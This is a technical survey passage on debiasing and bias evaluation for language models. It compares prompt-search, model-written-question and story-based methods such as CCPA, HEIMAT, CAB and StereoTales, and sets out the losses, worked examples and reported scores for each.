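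| Version of BERT | SEAT (ideal 0) | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50) | StereoSet stereotype score (ideal 50) | StereoSet language score (ideal 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.621 | 57.86 | 60.28 | 84.17 |
| CCPA without a prompt | 0.347 | 60.38 | 54.82 | 81.32 |
| CCPA with three vectors | 0.249 | 51.57 | 56.61 | 84.44 |
| CCPA with nine vectors | 0.174 | 49.06 | 54.80 | 82.62 |

The prompt clearly helped on SEAT and CrowS-Pairs, and without it the CrowS-Pairs score was worse than the original BERT's. On StereoSet, however, the stereotype score without a prompt was slightly better than with three vectors and about the same as with nine. Like the Auto-Debias study, this one has no comparison with random prompts. The Mahalanobis term mostly protected the model's language ability, since leaving it out lowered the language score by 2.6 to 5.5 points, depending on the length of the prompt.

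The prompts that CCPA learns are vectors that people cannot read. Looking up the real word nearest to each vector can be misleading, as Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Prompt Waywardness*. They trained prompt vectors for GPT-2 on five classification tasks, such as judging film reviews, while pulling the vectors towards an unrelated text. On four of the tasks, the nearest words matched the unrelated text almost perfectly, and accuracy fell by 2% or less on average. A prompt that sorts reviews by sentiment could therefore read like the instructions for another task. Khashabi and colleagues did not study social bias, but their result suggests that CCPA's vectors are unlikely to reveal in which contexts BERT treats women and men differently. The strings from Auto-Debias do contain readable words, such as "professional" and "domestic".

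### General Phrase Debiaser: stereotypes of several words

BERT fills each blank with one entry from its vocabulary, so a single blank cannot hold a phrase such as "mathematical theory". The General Phrase Debiaser, by Shi and colleagues, still uses beam search, but looks for prompts that separate the groups by phrases.

People first choose the topics (career, mathematics, art and science) and some seed terms for each. The career phrases come from an earlier study. For the other topics, a program collects phrases used as links on Wikipedia pages and keeps those closest in meaning to a seed. To measure closeness, it puts each phrase into 14 bland sentences such as "this is a [blank]", averages the vectors the model produces for them, and computes the cosine between this average and the seed's. The search list contains 624 phrases.

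A prompt for phrases of *n* vocabulary entries ends in *n* blanks. The score of a phrase is the sum of its parts' scores, each in its own blank, and the softmax turns these sums into probabilities:

$$p(w_1 \dots w_n \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{l=1}^{n} s_l(w_l)\right)$$

Suppose that after "he", "mathematical" scores 3 in the first blank and "theory" 2 in the second, while "dance" scores 2.5 and "art" 1.5. "Mathematical theory" then totals 5 and "dance art" 4, and if these were the only two phrases, their probabilities would be 0.73 and 0.27. The program does the same after "she" and computes the JSD between the two distributions. It adds up the JSDs across all phrase lengths and pairs of gender words. The search selects prompts that make this sum large, and fine-tuning then reduces it using the same kind of phrases.

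Adding the scores is a rough approximation because BERT fills all the blanks at once, so its score for "theory" does not depend on whether "mathematical" comes before it. The search also takes more computation, because each phrase length needs a prompt with a different number of blanks, and the model has to process each candidate once for every length.

Shi and colleagues report that the average SEAT effect fell from 0.35 to 0.12 for BERT, from 0.72 to 0.16 for ALBERT and from 0.79 to 0.52 for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Their starting figure for BERT differs from the 0.621 in the CCPA study, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. The improvements are weaker evidence of a general reduction in bias because the 14 sentences that helped to select the phrases come from SEAT itself, and the four topics are the ones that its gender tests cover. Shi and colleagues used no second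 test of social bias, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would appear on other tests.

### HEIMAT: sentences from a language model, groups from the target

Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, abandon the search. Their method, HEIMAT, has one language model write the prompts and lets the model under treatment supply the group words:

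1. DeepSeek, a chat model, writes sentences from six templates. Each sentence describes an unspecified person by a hobby, an adjective or a profession, and ends with a blank for the group. One English example is about someone who has driven long-haul trucks for twenty years and whose gender "is widely described as [blank]".
2. The model under treatment fills the blank, and the program keeps its five most probable words.
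3. Seven further prompts turn each of these words into a list of related ones. Four ask for an opposite ("The opposite word to *w* is [blank]"), two for a synonym and one for a connected word.
4. The program puts each word on the list back into the sentence and hides the hobby, adjective or profession instead. The result is a set of sentences that differ only in the group. For autoregressive models, it reorders the sentence so that the blank comes last.
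5. Fine-tuning reduces the JSD between the predictions within each set.

HEIMAT first has the model predict the group from the job, which draws on its stereotypes, and then trains it to predict the same jobs for each group. Because each model supplies its own group words, the training sets can reflect that model's associations, which a fixed word list cannot do.

HEIMAT was also faster than Auto-Debias, taking half an hour on the researchers' hardware instead of 20 hours. It needs many sentences, however. BERT's overall CrowS-Pairs score, originally 60.48, fell to 51.86 after debiasing with 20,000 sentences, but only to 57.63 with 5,000.

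The automatic steps can go wrong in ways that a handmade list would not. The procedure does not guarantee that the five most probable words name a group. A synonym prompt may turn "male" into "masculine", and equalizing the predictions for those two words does not reduce the gap between men and women. The wording of a sentence can also suggest the answer. One printed example describes the chief executive of a large technology company and continues "yet this person's race is still sometimes described as [blank]". The words "yet" and "still" imply that the person's race is surprising for a chief executive, so the model's answer partly reflects DeepSeek's phrasing.

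Lan and colleagues also adapted HEIMAT to French, where grammatical gender makes simple substitution difficult. A singer is "un chanteur" or "une chanteuse", so the noun reveals the gender the model is supposed to predict, and replacing a word for a man with one for a woman can make the article and adjectives wrong. They had a language model write new French sentences on the same templates instead of translating the English ones. The French truck-driver sentence begins with "une personne", a noun that is feminine whoever it refers to, and gives the profession in both forms, "conducteur ou conductrice". The example about race uses the word "origine" instead.

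The results in French were uneven. On the French version of CrowS-Pairs, where the ideal score is 50, CamemBERT's overall score moved from 57.36 to 50.69 and its gender score from 57.01 to 52.34. Its race score, however, fell from 53.04 to 41.74, further from 50 than before and on the other side. The overall score is therefore close to 50 partly because deviations in opposite directions cancel out.

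### Adaptive questions for chat models

A chat model usually answers a question with several paragraphs, and a difference between two next-word probabilities may never show up in them. The first step away from fixed sentence frames was to have a chat model write the test sentences. *BiasTestGPT* (2023) used ChatGPT to write them, with handmade frames like "[group] works as a [job]" as the baseline. *Learning from Red Teaming* (Su, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) automatically generated test cases that bring out gender bias in chat models. Putting these cases in the prompt as examples made the responses fairer without changing the model's weights.

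Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, combine model-written questions with a search. Every question contains a slot for the group, as in one where a "{male/female} co-founder" wants an email proposing how to divide a new company's shares. GPT-5-mini writes the questions, another model answers them, and GPT-5-mini also serves as the judge that compares the answers.

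The process starts from handwritten or previously generated questions and runs for up to 20 rounds of about 200 questions. Topics that have produced biased answers get more questions in the next round, unproductive ones get fewer, and part of each round always goes to new topics. Within a topic area, the question-writing model improves some promising questions, replaces others and writes new ones. The answering model responds three times to each version of a question, so a single odd answer counts for less.

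The judge reads all the answers together and gives four scores: how strongly they differ in a biased way (*B*, from 1 to 5), how relevant the group is to the question (*R*, 1 to 5), how openly the model acknowledges the bias (*A*, 1 to 5), and whether the difference comes from a refusal to answer (*F*, 0 to 1). The search maximises

$$\text{fitness} = B \cdot \frac{6-R}{5} \cdot \frac{6-A}{5} \cdot \left(1 - \frac{F}{2}\right)$$

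If the bias score is 4, the relevance 2 and the acknowledgement 1, with no refusal, the fitness is 4 × 0.8 × 1 × 1 = 3.2. If the model openly discusses the stereotype and the acknowledgement rises to 5, the fitness drops to 0.64, below the threshold for keeping a question (1.4 for sex, 1.8 for race and religion). Unlike the JSD, the formula therefore distinguishes a health question whose right answer differs between women and men from business advice that differs for no good reason.

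To compare models, Staab and colleagues ran the search on six smaller models, removed repetitive and badly written questions by hand, and kept 407 as a benchmark called CAB. They then used it to test nine leading models of 2025, none of which had been used in the search. This guards against one weakness of Auto-Debias, whose prompts come from the same model they are meant to diagnose. But the searches tried nearly 25,000 questions to find these, so the results reflect how models answer unusually revealing questions rather than typical ones.

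GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet showed the least bias overall, and Grok 4 and Qwen3-235B the most. In the company shares example, Grok 4 proposed 40% and the final say on key decisions when the founder was male, and an equal third when the founder was female. For more than 65% of the questions about sex, at least one of the nine models gave a biased answer. The average bias scores were low, between 1.41 and 1.95 on a scale where 1 means no bias. Because these averages are so close to 1, the judge's score for two sets of answers to the same question would be a useful baseline.

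The judge's scores were fairly reliable. In a study with 47 people, two human raters differed from each other about as much as a rater differed from the judge, although the people read summaries rather than the full answers. Claude 4 Sonnet also scored the answers about sex, and its scores were similar to those of GPT-5-mini.

### StereoTales: patterns across thousands of stories

Some stereotypes are visible only across many answers. One story about a female secretary is harmless, but a set of stories in which nearly all secretaries are women shows a stereotype. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) therefore had 23 models write more than 650,000 stories in ten languages and looked for patterns across them.

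Each prompt requests a story of about 200 words and specifies one attribute of the main character and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. The attribute has 79 possible values, including "senior", "Muslim" and "low income". The prompt also tells the model to reveal details of the character's background, which serve as the data. Three smaller language models then label the character's gender, religion, profession and other attributes in each story, using "unknown" if the text gives no clear evidence. When a person checked 30 stories by hand, the models' labels contradicted the person's on 4.8% of the attributes.

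For a fixed attribute *a* and an invented one *b*, the strength of an association is its lift:

$$\text{lift}(a, b) = \frac{p(b \mid a)}{p(b)}$$

If 10% of all characters worked in finance but 25% of the Jewish characters did, the lift would be 2.5. Le Jeune and colleagues keep associations that are statistically significant and have a lift of at least 2. The search therefore needs no list of stereotypes, and it finds harmless associations (old people are retired) as well as harmful ones. 247 people in the United Kingdom rated the associations, and an association counts as harmful if its median rating is at least 4 out of 5.

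All 23 models produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, alongside about 200 benign ones. All of them linked non-binary people with the arts, and 12 linked Jewish people with finance. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the 23, although models of its generation score almost perfectly on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. More capable models did no better than weaker ones. Forbidding stereotypical characters in the prompt made harmful associations less frequent, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters did not.

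About half of a model's harmful associations appeared with prompts in no more than two of the ten languages, so testing only in English would miss many of them. The British raters may not have recognised some stereotypes from other cultures, so the true number of harmful associations is probably higher.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Can people read the prompts? | Closeness to real use | Cost | What people still choose |
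|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCPA | No | Real sentences behind an artificial prefix | Two rounds of training on 10,510 sentences | Ten pairs of gender words |
| General Phrase Debiaser | Yes, but they make little sense | Low | A beam search with extra runs for each phrase length | Gender words, topics and seed terms |
| HEIMAT | Yes | Complete but stilted sentences | Half an hour | Templates and types of bias |
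| CAB | Yes | Requests for advice or a draft | About $150 per attribute to build, up to about $8 per attribute to test a model | Attributes, seed questions and names |
| StereoTales | Yes | Story writing on a fixed pattern | About $5,600 for 23 models | 79 attribute values and 36 situations |

People can notice mistakes in prompts they can read. Any reader can see that the "yet" in the HEIMAT sentence is loaded, but a similar flaw in a CCPA vector would go unnoticed.

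A test that names a group outright and allows only a short answer could overstate or understate the bias that appears in real use. In many CAB questions, users state their sex or race, which people rarely do when they want help with an email. When Staab and colleagues replaced these labels with typical names, such as James or Patricia, the fitness scores fell by about 40%. However, freer tasks seem to bring out more bias. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of models that also process images, found the least bias in exam questions with fixed answers, more in explanations of a term and the most in stories.

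Two newer projects extend the adaptive approach. *DyMT-ESB* (2026) has a language model continue a conversation over several turns, starting from a stereotype that may be only implied, and examines how bias develops. *DeepBias* (2026) applies adaptive questioning to models that process images. One agent adjusts the overall mix of questions, and another probes individual cases more deeply.

All of the methods depend on human choices. Le Jeune and colleagues rely on them least when looking for stereotypes, because they specify no associations in advance, but their list of attributes still limits what they can find. The list omits caste, for example, so a caste stereotype in the Hindi stories could only show up indirectly, through income or profession.

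Tests that use free text are also harder to connect to training. CCPA, the General Phrase Debiaser and HEIMAT all compute a difference that can be reduced directly by adjusting the model's weights. A judge's opinion of two long emails, or a pattern across thousands of stories, can't be used this directly, and neither CAB nor StereoTales includes a method for retraining the models it tests.

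## The loss that makes predictions the same for every group

In its second stage, Auto-Debias fine-tunes the model on the 500 prompts from the search. Fine-tuning needs a loss, which is a number that a program makes smaller by adjusting the network's weights. Guo and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), the same quantity that the search tries to make as large as possible. The loss for a prompt *x* is

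$$\text{loss}(x) = \sum_{k} \mathrm{JSD}\left(p^{(k)}_{1}, \dots, p^{(k)}_{m}\right)$$

Here *k* runs over the tuples of group words, such as (he, she) and (man, woman), and *p<sub>i</sub>*<sup>(*k*)</sup> is the model's prediction for the blank when the *i*-th word of tuple *k* stands in the prompt. The total loss is the average over all prompts in the set *P*:

$$L = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{x \in P} \text{loss}(x)$$

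Suppose that a prompt has a JSD of 0.133 for (he, she) and 0.050 for (man, woman). Its loss is the sum, 0.183. If a second prompt has a loss of 0.017, the total loss is the average of the two, 0.100. The loss compares predictions only within a tuple, so "he" and "man" may keep different predictions as long as "he" matches "she" and "man" matches "woman".

The loss depends only on the probabilities of the stereotype words. As with the search, Guo and colleagues do not say whether they rescale these probabilities to add up to 1. If they do, only the proportions among the stereotype words have to match across groups. Otherwise, each word adds to the JSD unless its probability is the same for every group, so "manager" must become equally probable after "he" and "she".

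### The effect of one update

To lower the loss, the program computes how it changes with each word's score. For word *w* and group *i* out of *m*, differentiating the JSD through the softmax (with rescaled probabilities) gives

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{JSD}}{\partial s_i(w)} = \frac{1}{m}\, p_i(w) \left[ \ln \frac{p_i(w)}{\bar{p}(w)} - \mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, \bar{p}) \right]$$

Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient. When a word is much more probable for one group than on average, the bracket is positive, so the word's score for that group falls. Because of the factor *p<sub>i</sub>(w)*, the scores of very improbable words barely change.

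In the running example, "manager" has a probability of 0.80 after "he" and 0.30 after "she". Its gradient is 0.095 after "he" and −0.110 after "she", and "receptionist" has the same values with the signs reversed. If the program subtracted these gradients from the scores, the probabilities of "manager" would become 0.77 and 0.35, and the JSD would drop from 0.133 to 0.092.

The program cannot set each score separately. It adjusts weights that the network uses for every prediction, so an update computed from "he professional domestic [blank]" also changes the model's predictions for other sentences. Debiasing depends on this effect because people are unlikely to type that exact string, but the effect can also damage predictions that were fine before.

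### A short training run

Guo and colleagues train for one epoch, using each prompt once, with the AdamW optimiser and a learning rate of 0.00001. AdamW scales its steps so that each update usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate. Even with a separate update for every prompt, 500 updates would shift a weight by roughly 0.005 at most. Guo and colleagues run the procedure five times on each model, on a single graphics card, and report average scores.

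Guo and colleagues liken the procedure to adversarial training, since the search changes the prompt to increase the JSD and the fine-tuning changes the model to decrease it. Other researchers had already used adversarial training to remove bias from classifiers and internal representations. Guo and colleagues say their work differs because it deals with pretrained language models and because the biased prompts are not adversarial examples. They don't explain the second point, but one reason is that an adversarial example is typically an ordinary input with a change so small that a person would ignore it, which causes a classifier to give a wrong answer where it had given the correct one. A biased prompt doesn't start from an ordinary input, and "he professional domestic [blank]" has no correct answer.

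### Many predictions have a loss of zero

The loss requires the groups to have equal predictions and is indifferent to what those predictions are. All of these outcomes satisfy it perfectly:

| Prediction after both "he" and "she" | manager | receptionist | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original average | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 |
| An even split | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Nearly always "manager" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |

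Starting from 0.80 and 0.30, the two predictions move towards each other, so they will most likely meet somewhere in between. But the loss does not keep their average fixed. The single update above already moved it from 0.550 to 0.558, and if updates from other prompts pushed both predictions up to 0.95, this loss would not bring them back down. Some later losses include an explicit target for that reason.

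A model can also minimize the loss by losing what it has learned about language. If BERT gave each of the roughly 30,000 entries in its vocabulary the same probability in every sentence, the JSD would be zero for all 500 prompts. *ADEPT* (Yang, Yu et al., 2022) makes the same point with the extreme case of a network with random weights, which has learned nothing and so should be completely unbiased.

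If the program does not rescale the probabilities, training can also lower the loss in a less drastic way, by making the compared words less likely. Suppose "manager" and "receptionist" together have 10% of the total probability after each pronoun, and training lowers this to 1% without changing the proportions. The JSD falls to a tenth of its former value, but when the model does predict one of the two jobs, it is as stereotyped as before.

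### Damaged models with good bias scores

Experiments with related losses show that this kind of failure happens in practice. The clearest one concerns MABEL, a method by He and colleagues that trains BERT on pairs of sentences in which the first implies the second, together with copies in which a program has swapped the gender words. The contrastive part of the loss gives the two sentences of a pair similar vectors, the alignment part compares each pair with its swapped copy, and the language-modelling part has BERT predict hidden words, as in pretraining.

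He et al. repeated the training, leaving out one part at a time. Without the language-modelling part, BERT's language score on StereoSet fell from 84.6 to 55.8, close to the 50 expected from random guessing. Its stereotype score moved from 56.2 to 51.1, closer to the ideal of 50, so the damaged model would look better if judged by that score alone.

They attribute this to the model's output layer, which turns internal vectors into word scores, no longer fitting the vectors it received. The vectors were still useful. He and colleagues fine-tuned each version to judge whether one sentence implies another, then tested it on pairs such as "The woman ate a bagel" and "The nurse ate a bagel", where neither sentence implies or contradicts the other. The version without language modelling recognised this in 97.6% of cases, and the full version in 98.3%.

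FairFil, an earlier method that corrects BERT's sentence vectors with an added filter, showed the same pattern. He and colleagues wrote their own implementation because FairFil's developers had released no code, and they left out one term of the original loss. Their version had a language score of 44.85, worse than guessing, and a stereotype score of 50.93, the closest to 50 in their comparison.

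| Model | StereoSet examples | Language score (ideal 100) | Stereotype score (ideal 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | gender | 84.17 | 60.28 |
| BERT with MABEL | gender | 84.6 | 56.2 |
| BERT with MABEL, no language modelling | gender | 55.8 | 51.1 |
| BERT with FairFil | gender | 44.85 | 50.93 |
| Large BERT | all types | 84.16 | 58.24 |
| Large BERT with DPCE | all types | 58.04 | 51.50 |

The last two rows come from Yang and colleagues, who tested DPCE, a method by Kaneko and Bollegala that trains the vectors of gender words and neutral words to be at right angles. The training was meant to reduce gender bias, but on the gender examples alone, the stereotype score was 59.66, the same as the original model's, while the language score stayed at 84.42. The improvement to 51.50 came entirely from the other examples, on topics such as race and religion, where the language score collapsed because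 the model could no longer process the sentences.

FairFil could no longer fill a blank sensibly, but it averaged 80.9 on GLUE, close to the original BERT's 81.8. A model can lose this ability and still score well on GLUE because developers attach a new output layer and fine-tune the network again for each task. Guo and colleagues used GLUE to check that Auto-Debias had preserved their models' language ability. They did not report StereoSet's language score, which would have been the more relevant check for models that predict words.

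Auto-Debias does not necessarily break models in the same way. MABEL's other two losses and FairFil work on internal vectors without using the output layer, which can then become mismatched with those vectors. The Auto-Debias loss compares the output layer's predictions, so a mismatch is less likely.

Autoregressive models can fail too, and the usual check may miss this. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, trained a model on news articles and required its internal vectors to be similar after different occupations. A constant λ set the weight of this requirement against ordinary next-word training. With λ at 1,000, the model wrote almost identical continuations for "I got a new job as a sheriff" and the same sentence with "designer". Both began "back for a hiring and replication at the SureStart" and had nothing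 to do with the job.

Before debiasing, 9.9% of the model's continuations mentioned the occupation in the prompt, compared with 1.8% after debiasing at λ = 100. Yet perplexity on unseen news articles rose only from 17.9 to 18.5, and it also barely rose on articles that contained the occupation words. Most words in an article do not depend on an occupation, so a model that has learned to ignore occupations predicts the text almost as well on average.

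### Keeping the language intact

Adding a language-modelling loss to the debiasing loss rules out the crudest solutions:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{debias}} + \lambda L_{\text{language}}$$

When the language-modelling loss is added to the JSD, forgetting the language increases the total loss. He and colleagues give language modelling a weight, λ, of 0.1. If the JSD is 0.133 and the loss on hidden words is 2, the total is 0.133 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.333. A model that gives all 30,000 vocabulary entries the same probability has a JSD of zero, but its loss on hidden words is ln 30,000, or about 10.3, so its total is 1.03.

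The extra term has a drawback, because the text used to train language ability also contains stereotypes. MABEL trains on both the original sentences and their gender-swapped copies, so a sentence about a female nurse comes with one about a male nurse. Huang and colleagues apply next-word training only to the original text, so that part of their loss can reinforce the associations that the other part reduces.

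ADEPT instead uses the KL divergence to penalise any departure of the model's internal vectors from those of the original model. This needs no correct answers, but the original vectors contain the bias as well as the language, so the two parts of the loss conflict here too.

Auto-Debias has no such term. Its safeguards are the short training run and the restriction to stereotype words. Guo and colleagues report that more training steps, prompts and group words make a model fairer, and can bring its SEAT score very close to 0, but harm its language ability. They recommend balancing the two. They publish no figures for the longer runs, so a developer cannot tell from the paper how much language ability a model loses for a given improvement in SEAT, or after how many epochs the harm begins.

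Yang and colleagues also limited the training for some of their tests. For CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which rely on BERT's existing output layer, they used a version of ADEPT trained for only 500 steps because it had changed the least. For SEAT and GLUE, they used one trained for 10 epochs. Their good SEAT and StereoSet results therefore come from two different models, so readers can't assume that either would do well on both.

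Lan and colleagues' HEIMAT, the most recent of these methods, has the least built-in protection for the model's language ability, because it reduces the JSD over the whole vocabulary and has no language-modelling term. BERT's average GLUE score still barely changed, from 79.24 before debiasing to 79.09 after. As FairFil shows, that is weak evidence when the model is given a new output layer. The Llama 2 result is stronger evidence because Lan and colleagues tested that model without further training, and its average fell only from 52.31 to 52.00. For StereoSet, they report stereotype scores but no language scores.

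### What other methods make equal

Auto-Debias equalises the probabilities of certain words in a blank. Other methods equalise something earlier in the network, or something about the finished text.

Before Auto-Debias, Garimella and colleagues (2021) introduced what they called an equalising loss in *He is very intelligent, she is very beautiful?*. According to Guo and colleagues, the loss equalises the associations of gender-specific words, and the method, unlike Auto-Debias, uses sentences from an outside collection of text. Guo and colleagues cite Garimella's results as evidence that some collections reduce bias and others introduce new biases, and this was their main reason for searching for prompts instead.

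ADEPT compares distances between vectors. Yang and colleagues collected 44,683 news sentences for each gender and 20,710 with neutral words such as "science". They average the model's vectors for all the male words to get one vector *e<sub>a</sub>*, do the same for the female words, and convert the distances to the neutral words into probabilities:

$$p(j \mid a) = \frac{e^{-\|e_a - e_j\|^2 / 2\rho^2}}{\sum_{k} e^{-\|e_a - e_k\|^2 / 2\rho^2}}$$

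where *e<sub>j</sub>* is the vector of neutral word *j* and ρ is 15. Suppose that "engineer" lies at a distance of 21.2 from the male average and "nurse" at 30. If there were no other neutral words, their probabilities would be 0.73 and 0.27. If the distances were the other way round for the female average, the JSD between the two distributions would be 0.111, and training would reduce it. The male and female vectors need not coincide as long as both have the same relative distances to the neutral words.

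ADEPT uses prompt vectors to reduce the difference between groups, whereas CCPA uses them to bring it out. ADEPT leaves BERT's 335 million weights unchanged and trains only 40 prompt vectors per layer, fewer than 2 million numbers in total. Removing the vectors restores the original model, including its bias.

ADEPT moved the CrowS-Pairs score from 55.73 to 48.85 and the overall stereotype score on StereoSet from 58.24 to 55.44, while the language score stayed near 84. Training all of BERT's weights with the same loss did worse on both tests. On SEAT the results were mixed. The association of men with mathematics and women with the arts went from 0.418 to −0.571, a larger effect in the opposite direction.

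Huang and colleagues wanted the texts that a model writes to be equally positive whichever occupation, country or name the prompt contains. They measure the remaining gap with the Wasserstein-1 distance:

$$W_1 = \int_0^1 \left| P(S > \tau) - P(S' > \tau) \right| d\tau$$

Here *S* and *S'* are the sentiment scores, between 0 and 1, of texts that follow the two versions of a prompt. For "baker" and "accountant" in GPT-2, the distance was 0.13, so the share of texts scoring above a threshold differed by 13 percentage points on average across all thresholds. This measure suits sentiment better than the JSD because it accounts for how far apart the scores are. If every text about bakers scored 0.61 and every text about accountants scored 0.60, the JSD would be at its maximum because the groups share no scores, but the Wasserstein distance would be only 0.01.

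Measuring the Wasserstein distance during training would require generating many texts for every prompt, which takes too much computation. The training loss instead uses the cosine distance between internal vectors. One version compares the vectors directly, and the other compares only what a small sentiment classifier extracts from them. When people rated the sentiment of 50 texts about designers and 50 about accountants, the second version had reduced the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of ratings from 0.333 to 0.056.

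MABEL's alignment loss works on pairs of sentences. If *a* and *b* are the vectors of the two sentences in a pair, and *a'* and *b'* those of the gender-swapped copies, the loss is the average over all pairs of

$$\left( \cos(a', b') - \cos(a, b) \right)^2$$

Suppose "A woman is slicing bread" and "A woman is preparing food" have a similarity of 0.80, and the same sentences about a man have a similarity of 0.70. The pair adds the squared difference, 0.01, to the sum. On its own, this loss would also be zero if every sentence had the same vector, but the contrastive part prevents that. Leaving out the alignment loss raised the CrowS-Pairs score from 50.8 to 54.2 but the StereoSet stereotype score only from 56.2 to 57.3, so most of MABEL's improvement on StereoSet came from its other parts.

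| Method | What it makes equal | Measure of the difference in training | Protection for the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Debias | Probabilities of stereotype words in a blank | JSD | One epoch, limited word list |
| HEIMAT | Probabilities of the whole vocabulary in a blank | JSD | No added term |
| ADEPT | Relative distances to neutral words | JSD | Frozen weights, penalty for changed vectors |
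| Huang and colleagues, first version | Internal vectors | Cosine distance | Next-word training |
| Huang and colleagues, second version | Sentiment features of those vectors | Cosine distance | Next-word training |
| MABEL | Similarity of the sentences in a pair | Squared difference | Hidden-word training |

### Differences that ought to remain

A loss that equalises more predictions can also erase more differences that are true or useful. Suppose a model gives "pregnant" a probability of 0.02 after "she is" and 0.0001 after "he is". Minimising the JSD over the whole vocabulary would reduce this difference along with the others. If both predictions settled at the average, the probability of "pregnant" after "he is" would rise about a hundredfold, to 0.01.

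Grammar is an even bigger problem. In "he washed [blank] hands", the obvious word is "his", and after "she" it is "her". If each has a probability of 0.90 with its own pronoun and zero with the other, the JSD is about 0.62. The difference between "manager" and "receptionist", when the two words share 1% of the total probability, contributes only 0.00133. A loss over the whole vocabulary would penalize correct pronouns far more than job stereotypes.

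HEIMAT avoids much of this because the blank in its sentences replaces a hobby, an adjective or a profession. It still equalises associations that are true, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate harmful stereotypes from common knowledge, such as that Christians are more likely than members of other religions to be in a church. Auto-Debias does not control what kind of word fits the blank. Almost anything could follow a string like "she former united choice for", so it needs the restriction to stereotype words.

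The second version of the sentiment loss also limits what changes. A text about a baker can still mention bread, and a text about an accountant can still mention money, as long as both are equally cheerful. In the model that Huang and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, 24.3% of continuations originally mentioned the occupation in the prompt. With λ at 1, the share was 11.9% when the loss compared sentiment features and 3.7% when it compared the whole vectors. Even the narrower loss removed about half of the model's references to the occupation, perhaps because no classifier isolates sentiment perfectly.

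A word list has a similar weakness. It determines which differences the loss penalises, but training changes weights that also affect words outside the list. "Nurse" and "pregnant" both occur more often near "she", so training that weakens the link with "nurse" could also weaken the link with "pregnant". Guo and colleagues do not report whether this happened. A developer could check by comparing the probability of "pregnant" after "she is" in the original and debiased models, and doing the same for a few dozen other words that are factually linked to a gender.

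## Choosing the distribution to aim for

The loss in Auto-Debias makes predictions match across groups, but it doesn't set a target distribution for them. A developer who wants to set one has to decide which prediction to align, since a model can predict the job from the gender or the gender from the job, and whether the target should be an even split or the proportions found in society.

### Predicting the job or predicting the gender

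*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* defines a separate condition for each direction. Demographic-invariant generation is the assumption about fairness from the first section: changing only the group in a prompt should leave the model's predictions roughly the same. Under stereotype-free inference, the prompt *x* contains a stereotype word such as "doctor", and the model has to predict the group without favouring either *d* or *d'*, the two groups:

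$$P(d \mid x) \approx P(d' \mid x)$$

Auto-Debias and HEIMAT both train for the invariant-generation condition. A model can meet it and still fail the other. Suppose a model writes 1,000 sentences, each about one person who is either a manager or a receptionist:

| | manager | receptionist | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| he | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| she | 320 | 80 | 400 |

Managers make up 80% of the men and 80% of the women, so the job does not depend on gender. Men make up 60% of both the managers and the receptionists because the model writes about men more often. It therefore favours "he" whenever it has to predict the gender, even though it has no stereotype about either job.

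The opposite can also happen. If there were 300 male and 300 female managers, and 100 male and 300 female receptionists, the managers would be evenly split, but 75% of the men would be managers, compared with 50% of the women. In a table like this, an even split in every job would make the two rows identical and so meet both conditions. This need not hold for a language model, because it fills the blanks in "He works as a [blank]" and "[blank] works as a manager" separately, and its predictions need not fit any single table.

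Kurita and colleagues' correction for prior probabilities mixes the two directions. They hide the group word, as stereotype-free inference requires, but then divide its probability by its probability when the job is hidden too. In the table above, "he" has a share of 60% among managers and 60% overall, so the association is ln 1, or zero. The corrected score therefore shows whether job and gender are related but does not reflect a general preference for "he".

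### Changing activations instead of weights

*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* reduces bias without any fine-tuning. It looks for the neurons that contribute most to the bias and holds their values constant. The method first selects stereotype words from a list of candidates that GPT-4 helped to write. It inserts each candidate into sentences such as "The gender of this [adjective] person is [blank]" and computes the entropy of the model's prediction:

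$$H = -\sum_{d} p(d) \ln p(d)$$

An even split between two groups has an entropy of 0.693, and a 90–10 split has an entropy of 0.325. The words with the lowest entropy have the most uneven splits. For gender in Llama 3.1, they included "gentle", "nurturing" and "cheerleader".

The method then examines the values that enter the network's output layer. It gives the neuron with value *h<sub>j</sub>* the score

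$$\text{score}(h_j) = h_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial B(\alpha h_j)}{\partial h_j} \, d\alpha$$

where *B* is a measure of bias. The integral follows the neuron's value from zero up to its actual level and adds up how strongly the bias measure responds along the way. In the forward version, *B* is 1/*H*, which is large when the model is confident about the gender. In the backward version, *B* is the JSD between the model's predictions of stereotype words for the different groups. The program ranks the neurons by their average score and sets the highest-ranking ones to a fixed constant.

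The backward version reduced bias more than the forward version on WinoBias, even though the researchers used WinoBias to test stereotype-free inference, which the forward version targets. Each WinoBias sentence hides a pronoun that could refer to either of two workers, as in "The developer argued with the designer because [blank] did not like the design". Llama 3.2 originally chose the stereotyped pronoun 91.4 percentage points more often than the other. The forward version reduced this gap to 18.7 points, and the backward version reduced it to 3.0. For Llama 3.1, the gap fell from 25.3 points to 5.1 with the forward version and 1.0 with the backward version. On StereoSet, which the researchers used to test invariant generation, neither version was consistently better. In these models, an intervention for one direction also helped with the other, although the definitions do not require it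 to.

The study also includes the random control that Auto-Debias lacks. Over 50 trials in each of StereoSet's four areas, the forward version generally gave Llama 3.1 better stereotype and language scores than randomly chosen neurons did. For professions, however, it reduced the bias but slightly worsened the language score.

### The case for each target

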